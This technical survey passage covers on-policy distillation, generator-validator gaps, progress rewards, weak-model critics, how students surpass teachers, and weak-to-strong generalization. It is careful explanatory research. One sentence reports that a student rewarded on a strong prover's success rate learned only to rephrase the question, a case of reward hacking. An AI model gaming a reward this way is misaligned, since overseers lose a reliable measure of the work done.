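Researchers call the mismatch between the answers a model writes and the answers it accepts the generator-validator gap. *RankAlign* (2025) measures it by the correlation between a model's log-odds of writing various answers and its log-odds of accepting them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a perfectly consistent model would show such a mismatch, because an answer's likelihood depends on how common its wording is as well as how correct it is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same condition, so a good judge accepts both, but writers use the first far more often. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but few people asked for an example would choose oganesson.

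The same thing happens with longer text. In one case, the task was to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model assigned a higher probability to a short, generic email with too few placeholders than to one that followed the instruction. When asked to judge the two emails, the model rejected the short one and accepted the other.

Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction from an idealised writer. This writer gives only answers it believes when asked for a right answer, and only answers it disbelieves when asked for a wrong one. Write $p_{\text{accept}}$ for the probability that it accepts an answer $y$, and $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ for the probabilities that it writes $y$ on the two requests. Then

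$$\frac{p_{\text{accept}}(y)}{1-p_{\text{accept}}(y)} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}(y)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(y)} \cdot r(y).$$

The factor $r$ compares how readily the writer uses those words in the two situations, and the researchers treat it as 1. Suppose a model writes "heart attack" with probability 0.8 on the first request and 0.008 on the second, and "myocardial infarction" with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001. "Heart attack" is eight times as likely as "myocardial infarction" on both requests, but each term is 100 times as likely on the first request as on the second, so both answers deserve the same acceptance. The researchers trained real models to rank answers by the corrected score, which agreed better with the models' own judgments and separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods did. They chose tasks on which models judge better than they write, so the results don't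 show how often models do so.

The distillation reward subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, which corrects for terms that both models rarely use. If both give "myocardial infarction" the same low probability, the student loses no reward for writing it. This correction works only where the models' word choices are similar, so a student that has learned a different but equally correct vocabulary still loses reward for using it.

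### How well likelihood tracks success

Likelihood carries some information about correctness. Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's token rewards over each complete answer written by R1-Distill-1.5B and checked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. They found that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.73 when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher and 0.75 when R1-Distill-7B was (this probability is the AUROC, and chance would give 0.5). The wrong answer scored higher in roughly a quarter of pairs.

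*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found similar values of 0.70 and 0.69 for two other teachers. It used a related score, the average difference between the two models' probabilities, on 120 answers to AIME problems, of which 17 were right. The comparison pools answers to easy and hard problems, so part of the separation may reflect problem difficulty rather than answer quality.

A higher AUROC does not mean better training. R1-Distill-7B had a slightly higher AUROC than JustRL-1.5B but failed to improve this student, while distillation from JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80 percent of the gap between student and teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token rewards push in different directions at different positions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

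The link to success is much weaker for single tokens. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 students answer each question 200 times and arranged the answers in a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. At important branches, they had the student finish the answer up to 100 times after each likely token and recorded how often it succeeded. They used these success rates to calculate the ideal update at each branch, which is the change in the student's token scores that would raise its chance of success fastest. They then compared the ideal update with the distillation update using a cosine, which is +1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

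Averaged over eight teachers, the cosine on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was +0.027 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and +0.026 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Values at individual positions covered almost the whole range from −1 to +1. If every position were a choice between two tokens, the cosine could only be +1 or −1, and an average of 0.027 would mean that the teacher pushed the student the right way about 51 percent of the time. Many disagreements between teacher and student were about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", or "therefore" or "so", and the loss treats these the same as disagreements about reasoning.

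The signal was better on wrong answers. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, the average cosine was 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones. Weighting each position by how much the choice of token mattered raised these to 0.093 and 0.010. Distillation can still work with such a weak signal because training adds it up over a very large number of tokens. But a student that is ahead of its teacher writes mostly right answers, and on those the teacher's preferences were almost unrelated to success. The experiment covered only small students and, for long mathematical reasoning, only four problems.

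Several 2026 methods filter the teacher's scores by checking the final answer. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps an answer for training only if its total distillation reward is positive when the answer is right or negative when it is wrong. In two experiments, 49 and 68 percent of answers failed this test. Those figures overstate the problem, because the average reward is minus the reverse KL, so almost every answer, right or wrong, has a negative total. A negative total doesn't by itself mean that training makes the answer less likely, because adding the same constant to every token's reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The expected update depends on how a reward compares with the others.

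For an 8-billion-parameter student learning from a copy of itself that had been through reinforcement learning, the filter raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.3 to 49.4. But training only on the answers that failed the test still raised the student from its starting score of 26.3 to 43.4, almost as much as training on the full set. Gan and colleagues conclude that such answers contain useful token-level information along with more noise. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar filter.

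### The teacher's signal in long answers

The teacher's scores also become less reliable as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher write the rest. After the first 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuations were right more often than the student's by 37 percentage points. After 16,000 tokens, the gap was 2 points. The student was probably struggling in answers this long, so the figures may exaggerate the decline for typical text. They also measure how well the teacher can continue the student's text, not the quality of its token scores.

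Training results support the same conclusion, though. Li and colleagues trained the same student with six limits on answer length, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, agreement between the student and the teacher collapsed late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the end of its answers and then progressively earlier.

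Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, call this supervision fidelity decay. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to AIME problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the lower the probability it gave its top choice of next token. The teacher stayed considerably more confident on its own text, so length alone does not explain the decline. The student's text had become unlike anything the teacher would write. In training, scores rose as the limit on answer length went from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000, and fell at 39,000.

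When a teacher gives similar probabilities to many tokens, its log-probability hardly varies with the student's choice among them. If the teacher's term in the formula is constant, the reward is highest for the tokens the student writes least often. This suggests that training spreads out the student's probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining signal reinforces the student's existing habits. Such spreading would fit the erratic endings that Li and colleagues saw, where the teacher's own distribution had also spread out.

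Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that looks one token ahead. At an uncertain position, they reward those of the student's most probable tokens that would leave the teacher most confident about the next token. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six benchmarks by 2.57 points, and its score on AIME 2026 by 4.92 points with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The extra reward keeps the student close to text that is familiar to the teacher. But the teacher's confidence does not guarantee correctness, as the last token of the ice-cube answer shows, and in both studies the teacher was more capable than the student. A student that outperforms its teacher by using methods the teacher lacks would probably leave familiar text sooner, and this reward would discourage that.

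### Rewarding progress instead of likelihood

A dense signal can measure something other than likelihood. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used people's ratings of individual solution steps to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a new solution. This supervision is limited by which errors the raters and the model can detect, whether or not they could have written the solution. Human ratings of every step are expensive, so later researchers scored steps automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it got the right answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that these automatic versions had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 percent.

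Setlur and colleagues argued that the reward should be the change in the success rate, and that a separate model should be the one whose success rate counts. They call this model the prover. Write $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the prover's chance of reaching the right answer from partial solution $s$ after step $a$, and $V^{\mu}(s)$ for its chance before that step. The progress of the step is

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s).$$

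Suppose the prover succeeds in 10 percent of attempts from the student's text so far. If one candidate step raises this to 30 percent and another lowers it to 5 percent, the steps' rewards are +0.20 and −0.05. The good step earns its reward even if the prover would be very unlikely to write it, because the reward depends only on how much the step changes the prover's success rate.

In the sum of the rewards for a complete answer, the intermediate terms cancel because each step's starting success rate is the previous step's finishing rate. The total is 1 minus the prover's initial success rate if the final answer is right, and 0 minus that rate if it is wrong. With exact success rates, no wrong answer can have a higher total than a right answer to the same problem. In practice, a trained network predicts each step's progress, so the rewards include its errors. Setlur and colleagues add this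 reward to the ordinary outcome reward rather than using it alone.

How much the progress reward helps depends on the prover. If the student acts as its own prover, the update is the same as with the outcome reward alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates the student's progress. A very weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so measured progress is zero at almost every step in both cases. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the student learned only to rephrase the question, since this kept the prover's chance of success high. In their analysis, a prover can help without being better than the student. It helps more when its progress values differ widely among the steps the student might take, and less when they rank those steps in the opposite order to the student's own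 chances of success.

The experiments used Gemma 2 models on competition mathematics. Students of 2 and 9 billion parameters ended more than 7 points higher with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both students. The students overtook the provers within a few updates and kept improving. When the researchers used progress scores to guide a search over solution steps rather than to train, a 27-billion-parameter model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

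The evidence for weak provers has limits. In an artificial task with precisely controlled prover strength, all the provers that helped were stronger than the student was at the start. Every progress estimate also depends on checking final answers against an answer key. A weak model can help a stronger student under these rewards because the key, not the weak model, determines what counts as success. Two years later, *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) applied a similar idea to distillation. It weights each token of the teacher's signal by its predicted effect on the task reward, and suppresses or reverses tokens predicted to lower that reward.

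### A weaker model as critic

A weak supervisor can also comment in words. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model critique the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic can simply suggest checking a boundary case or point out a missing condition. It doesn't have to solve the problem or state whether the answer is right.

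Without any training, the revisions improved results on all three benchmarks. The share of problems solved is in percent.

| Benchmark | Strong model and critic | One attempt, without → with critique | Sixteen attempts, without → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Phi-4, 14 and 3.8 billion parameters | 50.5 → 52.0 | 83.8 → 90.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4, 14 and 3.8 billion parameters | 61.6 → 72.1 | 77.8 → 90.8 |
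| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3, 8 and 1.7 billion parameters | 71.7 → 75.0 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

The critic alone solved 40 percent of the AIME problems, far fewer than the model it was criticising. The gains on AIME amount to two problems out of sixty.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the content of the critiques, because the comparison lacks a strong model that revises its answer without one. Another test suggests that a second try matters a lot. Jin and colleagues picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and had the strong model revise all its answers with them. With sixteen attempts on IFEval, the model still solved 88.0 percent, compared with 77.8 percent without revision. On GPQA Diamond, however, these harmful critiques lowered the result to 83.3 percent, slightly below the result without revision, while well-chosen critiques raised it to 92.4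 percent.

To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model with on-policy critique distillation. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model writes a revision. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. A frozen copy of the strong model then reads the critique and scores every token of the original answer, and the strong model trains toward those scores without seeing the critique. This is self-distillation, with the critique as the extra information. The loss doesn't use the weak model's token probabilities, so the strong model isn't trained to imitate how the weak model writes.

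On IFEval, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent and stayed there until the end of training. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent after its sixth pass through the data but finished at 39.3, a net gain of about one question out of 121.

The outcome filter adds information the critic lacks, which is whether each revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with tasks that may not have reliable labels, but the filter depends on such labels. It also accepts a critique if the original answer was already right and the revision left it right, which is one reason for the second check. The experiments don't include training on the same outcome information without a critic, so they don't show how much the weak model contributed. On work that nobody can grade, the method would have to rely on the second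 check alone, which is itself a judgment.

### When judging is not easier than doing

Plans to use judgment in place of likelihood usually assume that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true for some problems, such as factorisation, where multiplying two numbers to check a proposed answer takes far less work than finding the factors. Language models' knowledge of facts often follows the same pattern. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four families, at two sizes each. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact. When training continued on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

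The pattern did not hold when the researchers changed a fact by replacing the answer in the training sentences. The models soon gave the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both as correct. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now false. In this case, a teacher's likelihood would have been a better guide to the current answer than its verdict.

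Skill at judging doesn't always follow skill at answering either. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on questions nobody had yet answered, found that as models became more capable, their lead in judging over answering tended to grow, though the trend was noisy. But OpenAI's o3 was better at judging answers than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at giving them. A supervisor's accuracy as a judge therefore needs to be tested separately, on the kind of work it will judge.

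### Which limit comes from density and which from imitation

Supervising more tokens can add little to a student's score or even lower it. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student under a 4-billion-parameter teacher and applied the loss to a random subset of the tokens. The student scored 38.4 percent on MATH-500 with 80 percent of the tokens and 30.2 percent with all of them. When the student was as large as the teacher, it scored 70.6 percent with a random tenth of the tokens and 71.2 percent with all of them.

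Zhao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the logarithm in the reward. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is ln 10, or 2.30. The reward is the same if the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, although neither model would normally write that token. When the researchers selected the tenth of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, both models gave about a fifth of them a probability of at most 1 percent, and that fifth accounted for half of the total reward. Replacing these tokens with others improved the student.

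The density of supervision affects how fast a student learns and how much noise it takes in. Scoring every token makes supervision less reliable because it includes tokens on which the teacher has little useful to contribute, and these become more common late in a long answer. The ceiling at the teacher's level comes from imitation. Scoring only one token in ten would not remove it, because each score would still pull the student toward the teacher's probabilities. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards are also dense, yet their students kept improving after passing the provers. By contrast, JustRL-1.5B lost its gains when it trained toward its own earlier probabilities.

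When a teacher can recognise better work than it usually writes, training a student to imitate it also sets a lower limit than training on its judgments would. A weak supervisor that judges well is therefore underused if it supplies only token probabilities. To use its judgment, we can ask it for verdicts or critiques, or measure whether a step helps it reach an answer that someone can check.

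## How a student can beat the teacher it imitates

A chess model trained only to predict the moves of players rated below 1000, with no reward and no stronger player to copy, can play at a rating of about 1500. This is consistent with the teacher ceiling, which assumes four conditions on training, a single teacher, and that the student and teacher sample answers from their probabilities in the same way. If any of these assumptions fails, a student can overtake its teacher, even if it has no more ability than the teacher.

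### Averaging out independent errors

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such experts, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

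A student that trains on all three experts' answers learns how often they give each answer to each question.

| Experts who are right | Share of questions | Student's probability for the right answer | Student's most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.67 | Right |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.33 | Wrong |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0 | Wrong |

If the student samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 60 percent of the time, the same as each expert, but this rises to 64.8 percent if it always gives its most probable answer. The training is the same in both cases, and only the sampling temperature differs. Sampling at temperature τ means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature near 0 the student almost always gives its most probable answer.

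Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a chess model can outperform the players it imitates. They selected games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 from about a billion played on Lichess in 2023, and trained a separate 50-million-parameter model on each set. The training data included moves and results but no ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither passed its cutoff.

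Weak players often find a reasonable move, but each blunders in a different way, so the good move can still be the most common one. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions.

The model with the 1500 cutoff did not surpass the players it imitated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who does the same. In positions common enough to compare, stronger players' moves were less varied. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game.

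They also proved that the effect disappears if the student matches the experts' combined probabilities exactly and samples from them unchanged. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. The gain therefore comes from sampling differently. Unlike a human player, a language model teacher has a temperature setting, and a perfect copy has no advantage over that teacher at the same temperature.

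Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the result to experts who are usually wrong. They invented a large collection of facts, simulated experts who each knew a random 20 percent of them, and trained a small language model on the experts' writing. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly. The wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was the most common one even without a majority.

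### When the errors are shared

Averaging helps much less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between any two of $N$ voters is $\rho$, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent voters they are worth as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above 5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise shows that the uncertainty in the vote never shrinks to zero while the correlation persists.

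As voting uses more samples from a single model, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. A teacher that usually gives the same wrong answer to a question will therefore pass that answer on to the student, however many samples the student sees.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were individually more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, while at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An equal vote can be less accurate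 than its best member simply because the other members are weaker, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

### Self-distillation as regularisation

Students have also beaten single teachers of their own size. In the original form of self-distillation, a network trains on labelled data, and a fresh network of the same design then trains on the first one's predictions. The teacher is given no worked solution or other extra information. Most of this research was done before 2025 with image classifiers.

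In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Four students from one network family, trained only on their teachers' predictions, had error rates 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than their teachers'. The largest drop was from 18.25 to 16.95 percent, but another student of that teacher, trained from a different random start, reached only 17.61 percent, so part of the improvement was luck. On the easier CIFAR-10, five of eight students improved and three got slightly worse. Further generations of students brought inconsistent gains that soon levelled off. With language models, the method worked only when the loss also included the true next words, which don't come from the teacher.

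Gains over strong teachers can be very small. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) gives an example in which accuracy rose from 97.16 to 97.40 percent.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained how a student could improve without any new information about the task. Regularisation is a preference for simple functions, which keeps a model from fitting the noise in its data. In their analysis, the learner chooses the simplest function that fits its labels to within a set tolerance. The labels can be split into components, each with a number $d$ that is large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones. One round of training multiplies each component by

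$$\frac{d}{d+c},$$

where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. The outputs become the labels for the next round, so the factors accumulate.

If $c$ stays at 1 (in the full analysis it changes from round to round), a smooth component with $d = 9$ keeps 90 percent of its size in each round, and a jagged one with $d = 1$ keeps half. After four rounds, the smooth component is at 66 percent of its original size and the jagged one is at 6 percent. If the jagged components are mostly noise, losing them improves the model at first. Later rounds also shrink the real pattern, and eventually the solution collapses to zero. When Mobahi and colleagues tested self-distillation on image classifiers, test accuracy improved over the first rounds and then fell.

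Realizability fails here because the preference for simplicity prevents the student from reproducing its teacher. With a tolerance of zero, the first model reproduces its labels exactly and every later round returns the same model. If a teacher consistently mislabels a whole category, the mistake may be as smooth a pattern as the correct labels, and self-distillation would keep both.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the student's advantage depends on imperfect imitation. When a student learned from the predictions of a teacher of the same design, adding more synthetic images to the training data made it agree with the teacher more often and lowered its accuracy toward the teacher's. When the teacher was a combination of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, closer agreement slightly raised the student's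 accuracy. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) similarly argues that certain systematic departures from the teacher make a student better.

More rounds of self-distillation can help if the student also has the true labels. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) kept the labels in the loss and chose the best balance between labels and teacher at each round. In linear regression, repeated rounds could reduce the avoidable error more than a single round did, by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. On real datasets, the method reduced error by up to 47 percent. The ceiling doesn't apply to these students because they were still learning from the labels.

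The classic effect also depends on training the student from a fresh initialization. In on-policy distillation, a student that begins as an exact copy of its teacher gets a reward of zero on every token and never changes.

### Sampling more sharply than the teacher

A language model that samples text at a temperature of 1 and trains on it doesn't improve either. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(v)\big] = \sum_v \nabla p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

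In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved models by training them on their own text, sampled in a different way. Each model wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at an altered temperature and with the least probable tokens excluded. It then trained on these solutions, which nobody had checked for correctness. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4 percent in one attempt to 55.3 percent. Adjusting the original model's temperature at test time raised its score only to 43.5 percent. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points from the training.

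In code, some positions allow only one correct token, while others allow several good ones, such as the start of a loop or of a recursive call. Lowering the temperature everywhere reduces errors at the first kind of position but also reduces variety at the second. Training with the improbable tokens excluded removes many bad options while keeping several good ones. Correct solutions were not the main source of the gain. In one run with a sampling temperature of 2 and no tokens excluded, about 62 percent of the model's outputs contained no extractable code. Training on these outputs still raised its score to 48.1 percent.

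Another approach sharpens whole answers instead of single tokens. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescales. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers 0.1. With $\alpha = 4$, the probability of the right answer becomes

$$\frac{0.3^4}{0.3^4 + 7 \times 0.1^4} \approx 0.92.$$

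If the answer with probability 0.3 is wrong and the right one has probability 0.1, the same operation reduces the right answer's probability to about 0.01. Sharpening therefore helps only on questions where the model already favours the right answer. Where the model consistently favours a wrong answer, sharpening makes it give that answer more often.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) found that drawing from this distribution can make an untrained base model's single answers about as good as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, but it takes a lot of computation for every question. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a student to produce the sharpened answers directly. In their main experiments, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, and training used no answer key. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems,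 rose by up to 23.0 points over the untrained model at the same temperature.

That result used a Qwen mathematics model, a type known to improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness. Other model families improved too, which makes the finding more credible. A model that had already trained on verified rewards gained 4.4 points, but the standard error was about 2.9 points, so that gain is uncertain.

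Sharpening changes the distribution the student imitates, and this changes the limit on the student's performance. A student that matches the sharpened distribution exactly performs as well as the teacher would if its answers were sampled from that distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) treats this improvement as computational rather than statistical, meaning that good answers become easier to sample. However, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that sharpening can remove the variety that a later vote over several answers depends on.

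### Combining teachers with different strengths

A student of several teachers can beat all of them even if it matches their combined probabilities exactly and samples without sharpening. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other. On a test divided equally between the fields, both score 60 percent. If each specialist writes 80 percent of the training text in their own field, the student scores 78 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78). If both write equally often in both fields, the student scores 60 percent.

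A student that imitates several teachers can beat each of them across a whole test, but on each question it still does no better than the best teacher for that question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, when the teachers are two experts, the student can beat both only if the better expert on a question tends to be the one who writes about it. In their experiments, individual experts knew only 1 or 10 percent of the invented facts, but the student approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. This works even when non-specialists share a misconception, provided the specialists don't share it and write about the subject more.

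Developers who merge specialist models choose the teacher for each prompt themselves. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) trained one image generator with four specialist teachers. The student beat the original base model on all six measures, but individual specialists still did better on several of the criteria they had been trained for.

A student with several teachers doesn't always benefit from every one. In experiments with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. The feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated training. Rescaling the feedback in each domain improved the result. New teachers can also weaken skills that none of them covers.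 According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA countered this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an additional teacher.

Imitation may not be the main source of the combined skill. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merging the weights of multimodal specialists closed 67 percent of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation.

Students can sometimes answer questions that none of their teachers could. One expert may know who a person's employer is, and another may know where that employer is based. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a student of both could say where the person's employer is based. The student had already seen 80,000 examples of two-step facts, each from within a single expert's field. It answered 34 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out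 the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. The coverage condition fails here because the test questions lie outside the training data. The experts wrote only true facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a student combines their errors.

### Gains that no teacher chose or checked

The teachers in these experiments did not identify or check the student's better answers. Players rated below 1000 did not pick out the moves that would win at 1500, and image classifiers did not flag which of their own predictions were noise. The improvement came from a rule that someone else built into the training or sampling, such as taking the most common answer, preferring a simpler function or relying on the specialist. Weak-to-strong generalization can benefit from some of the same effects.

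Each rule works only for certain kinds of error, and the teacher's probabilities don't show which kind is present. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines training that uses a model's own confidence or majority vote as the reward, and finds that it sharpens the model's initial distribution, which amplifies correct answers when confidence tracks correctness and reinforces errors when it doesn't. A developer has to check some of the answers independently to find out which is happening.

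## What happens when the supervisor is the weaker model

A large language model trained on a smaller model's answers usually becomes more accurate than the smaller model, even though many of those answers are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues showed this on more than twenty tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Their result is compatible with the teacher ceiling, because the student becomes more accurate than its teacher only by failing to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. When the researchers made the mistakes trivially easy to copy, the gain almost disappeared.

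### A small model labels data for a large one

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked with pretrained relatives of GPT-4, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. For each task they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This model became the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels.
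3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{fully supervised model} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the student 75 percent and the fully supervised model 90 percent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A perfect copy of the supervisor has a PGR of 0, and a student that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1.

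| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| First move of a chess puzzle | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little |

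The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to real oversight because developers use a reward model's predictions as the reward when they train assistants. Plain weak supervision worked worst on this task. A positive PGR doesn't guarantee that the supervision helped. On chess puzzles, some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

The biggest improvement came from letting the student overrule its supervisor. Burns and colleagues replaced each label with a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

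$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat{f}.$$

Here $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and $\hat{f}$ is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the right answer is yes, the supervisor gives it 0.4 and the student gives it 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training makes the student more confident in its right answer. Training on the supervisor's probability alone would pull the student's probability down toward 0.4. If the student had been wrong, the same loss would have reinforced its mistake.

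With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made small students slightly worse. The rounding rule assumed that half of the answers in each batch were yes, which was reasonable only because the researchers had balanced the datasets. Their early tests of confidence losses on highly unbalanced data gave negative results.

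A different method improved reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

### Signs that students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues trained their students on too little data to copy the supervisor perfectly, but the students still moved toward copying it. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, the PGR was 0.15 higher at the best point in training than at the end. Finding that point required correct labels. Using only the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR 0.10 lower than at the best point. In the distillation experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, larger students of smaller teachers also improved at first and then got worse.

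The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student that made no mistakes would agree only as often as its supervisor was right, so the extra agreement must come from shared mistakes. Larger students shared fewer of these mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data.

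They tested this idea by changing the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. The student was a linear classifier that judged answers to science questions from the internal features of a language model. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and the student barely improved on them. In another, they flipped correct labels at random. No pattern in the features could predict those errors, and the student became far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

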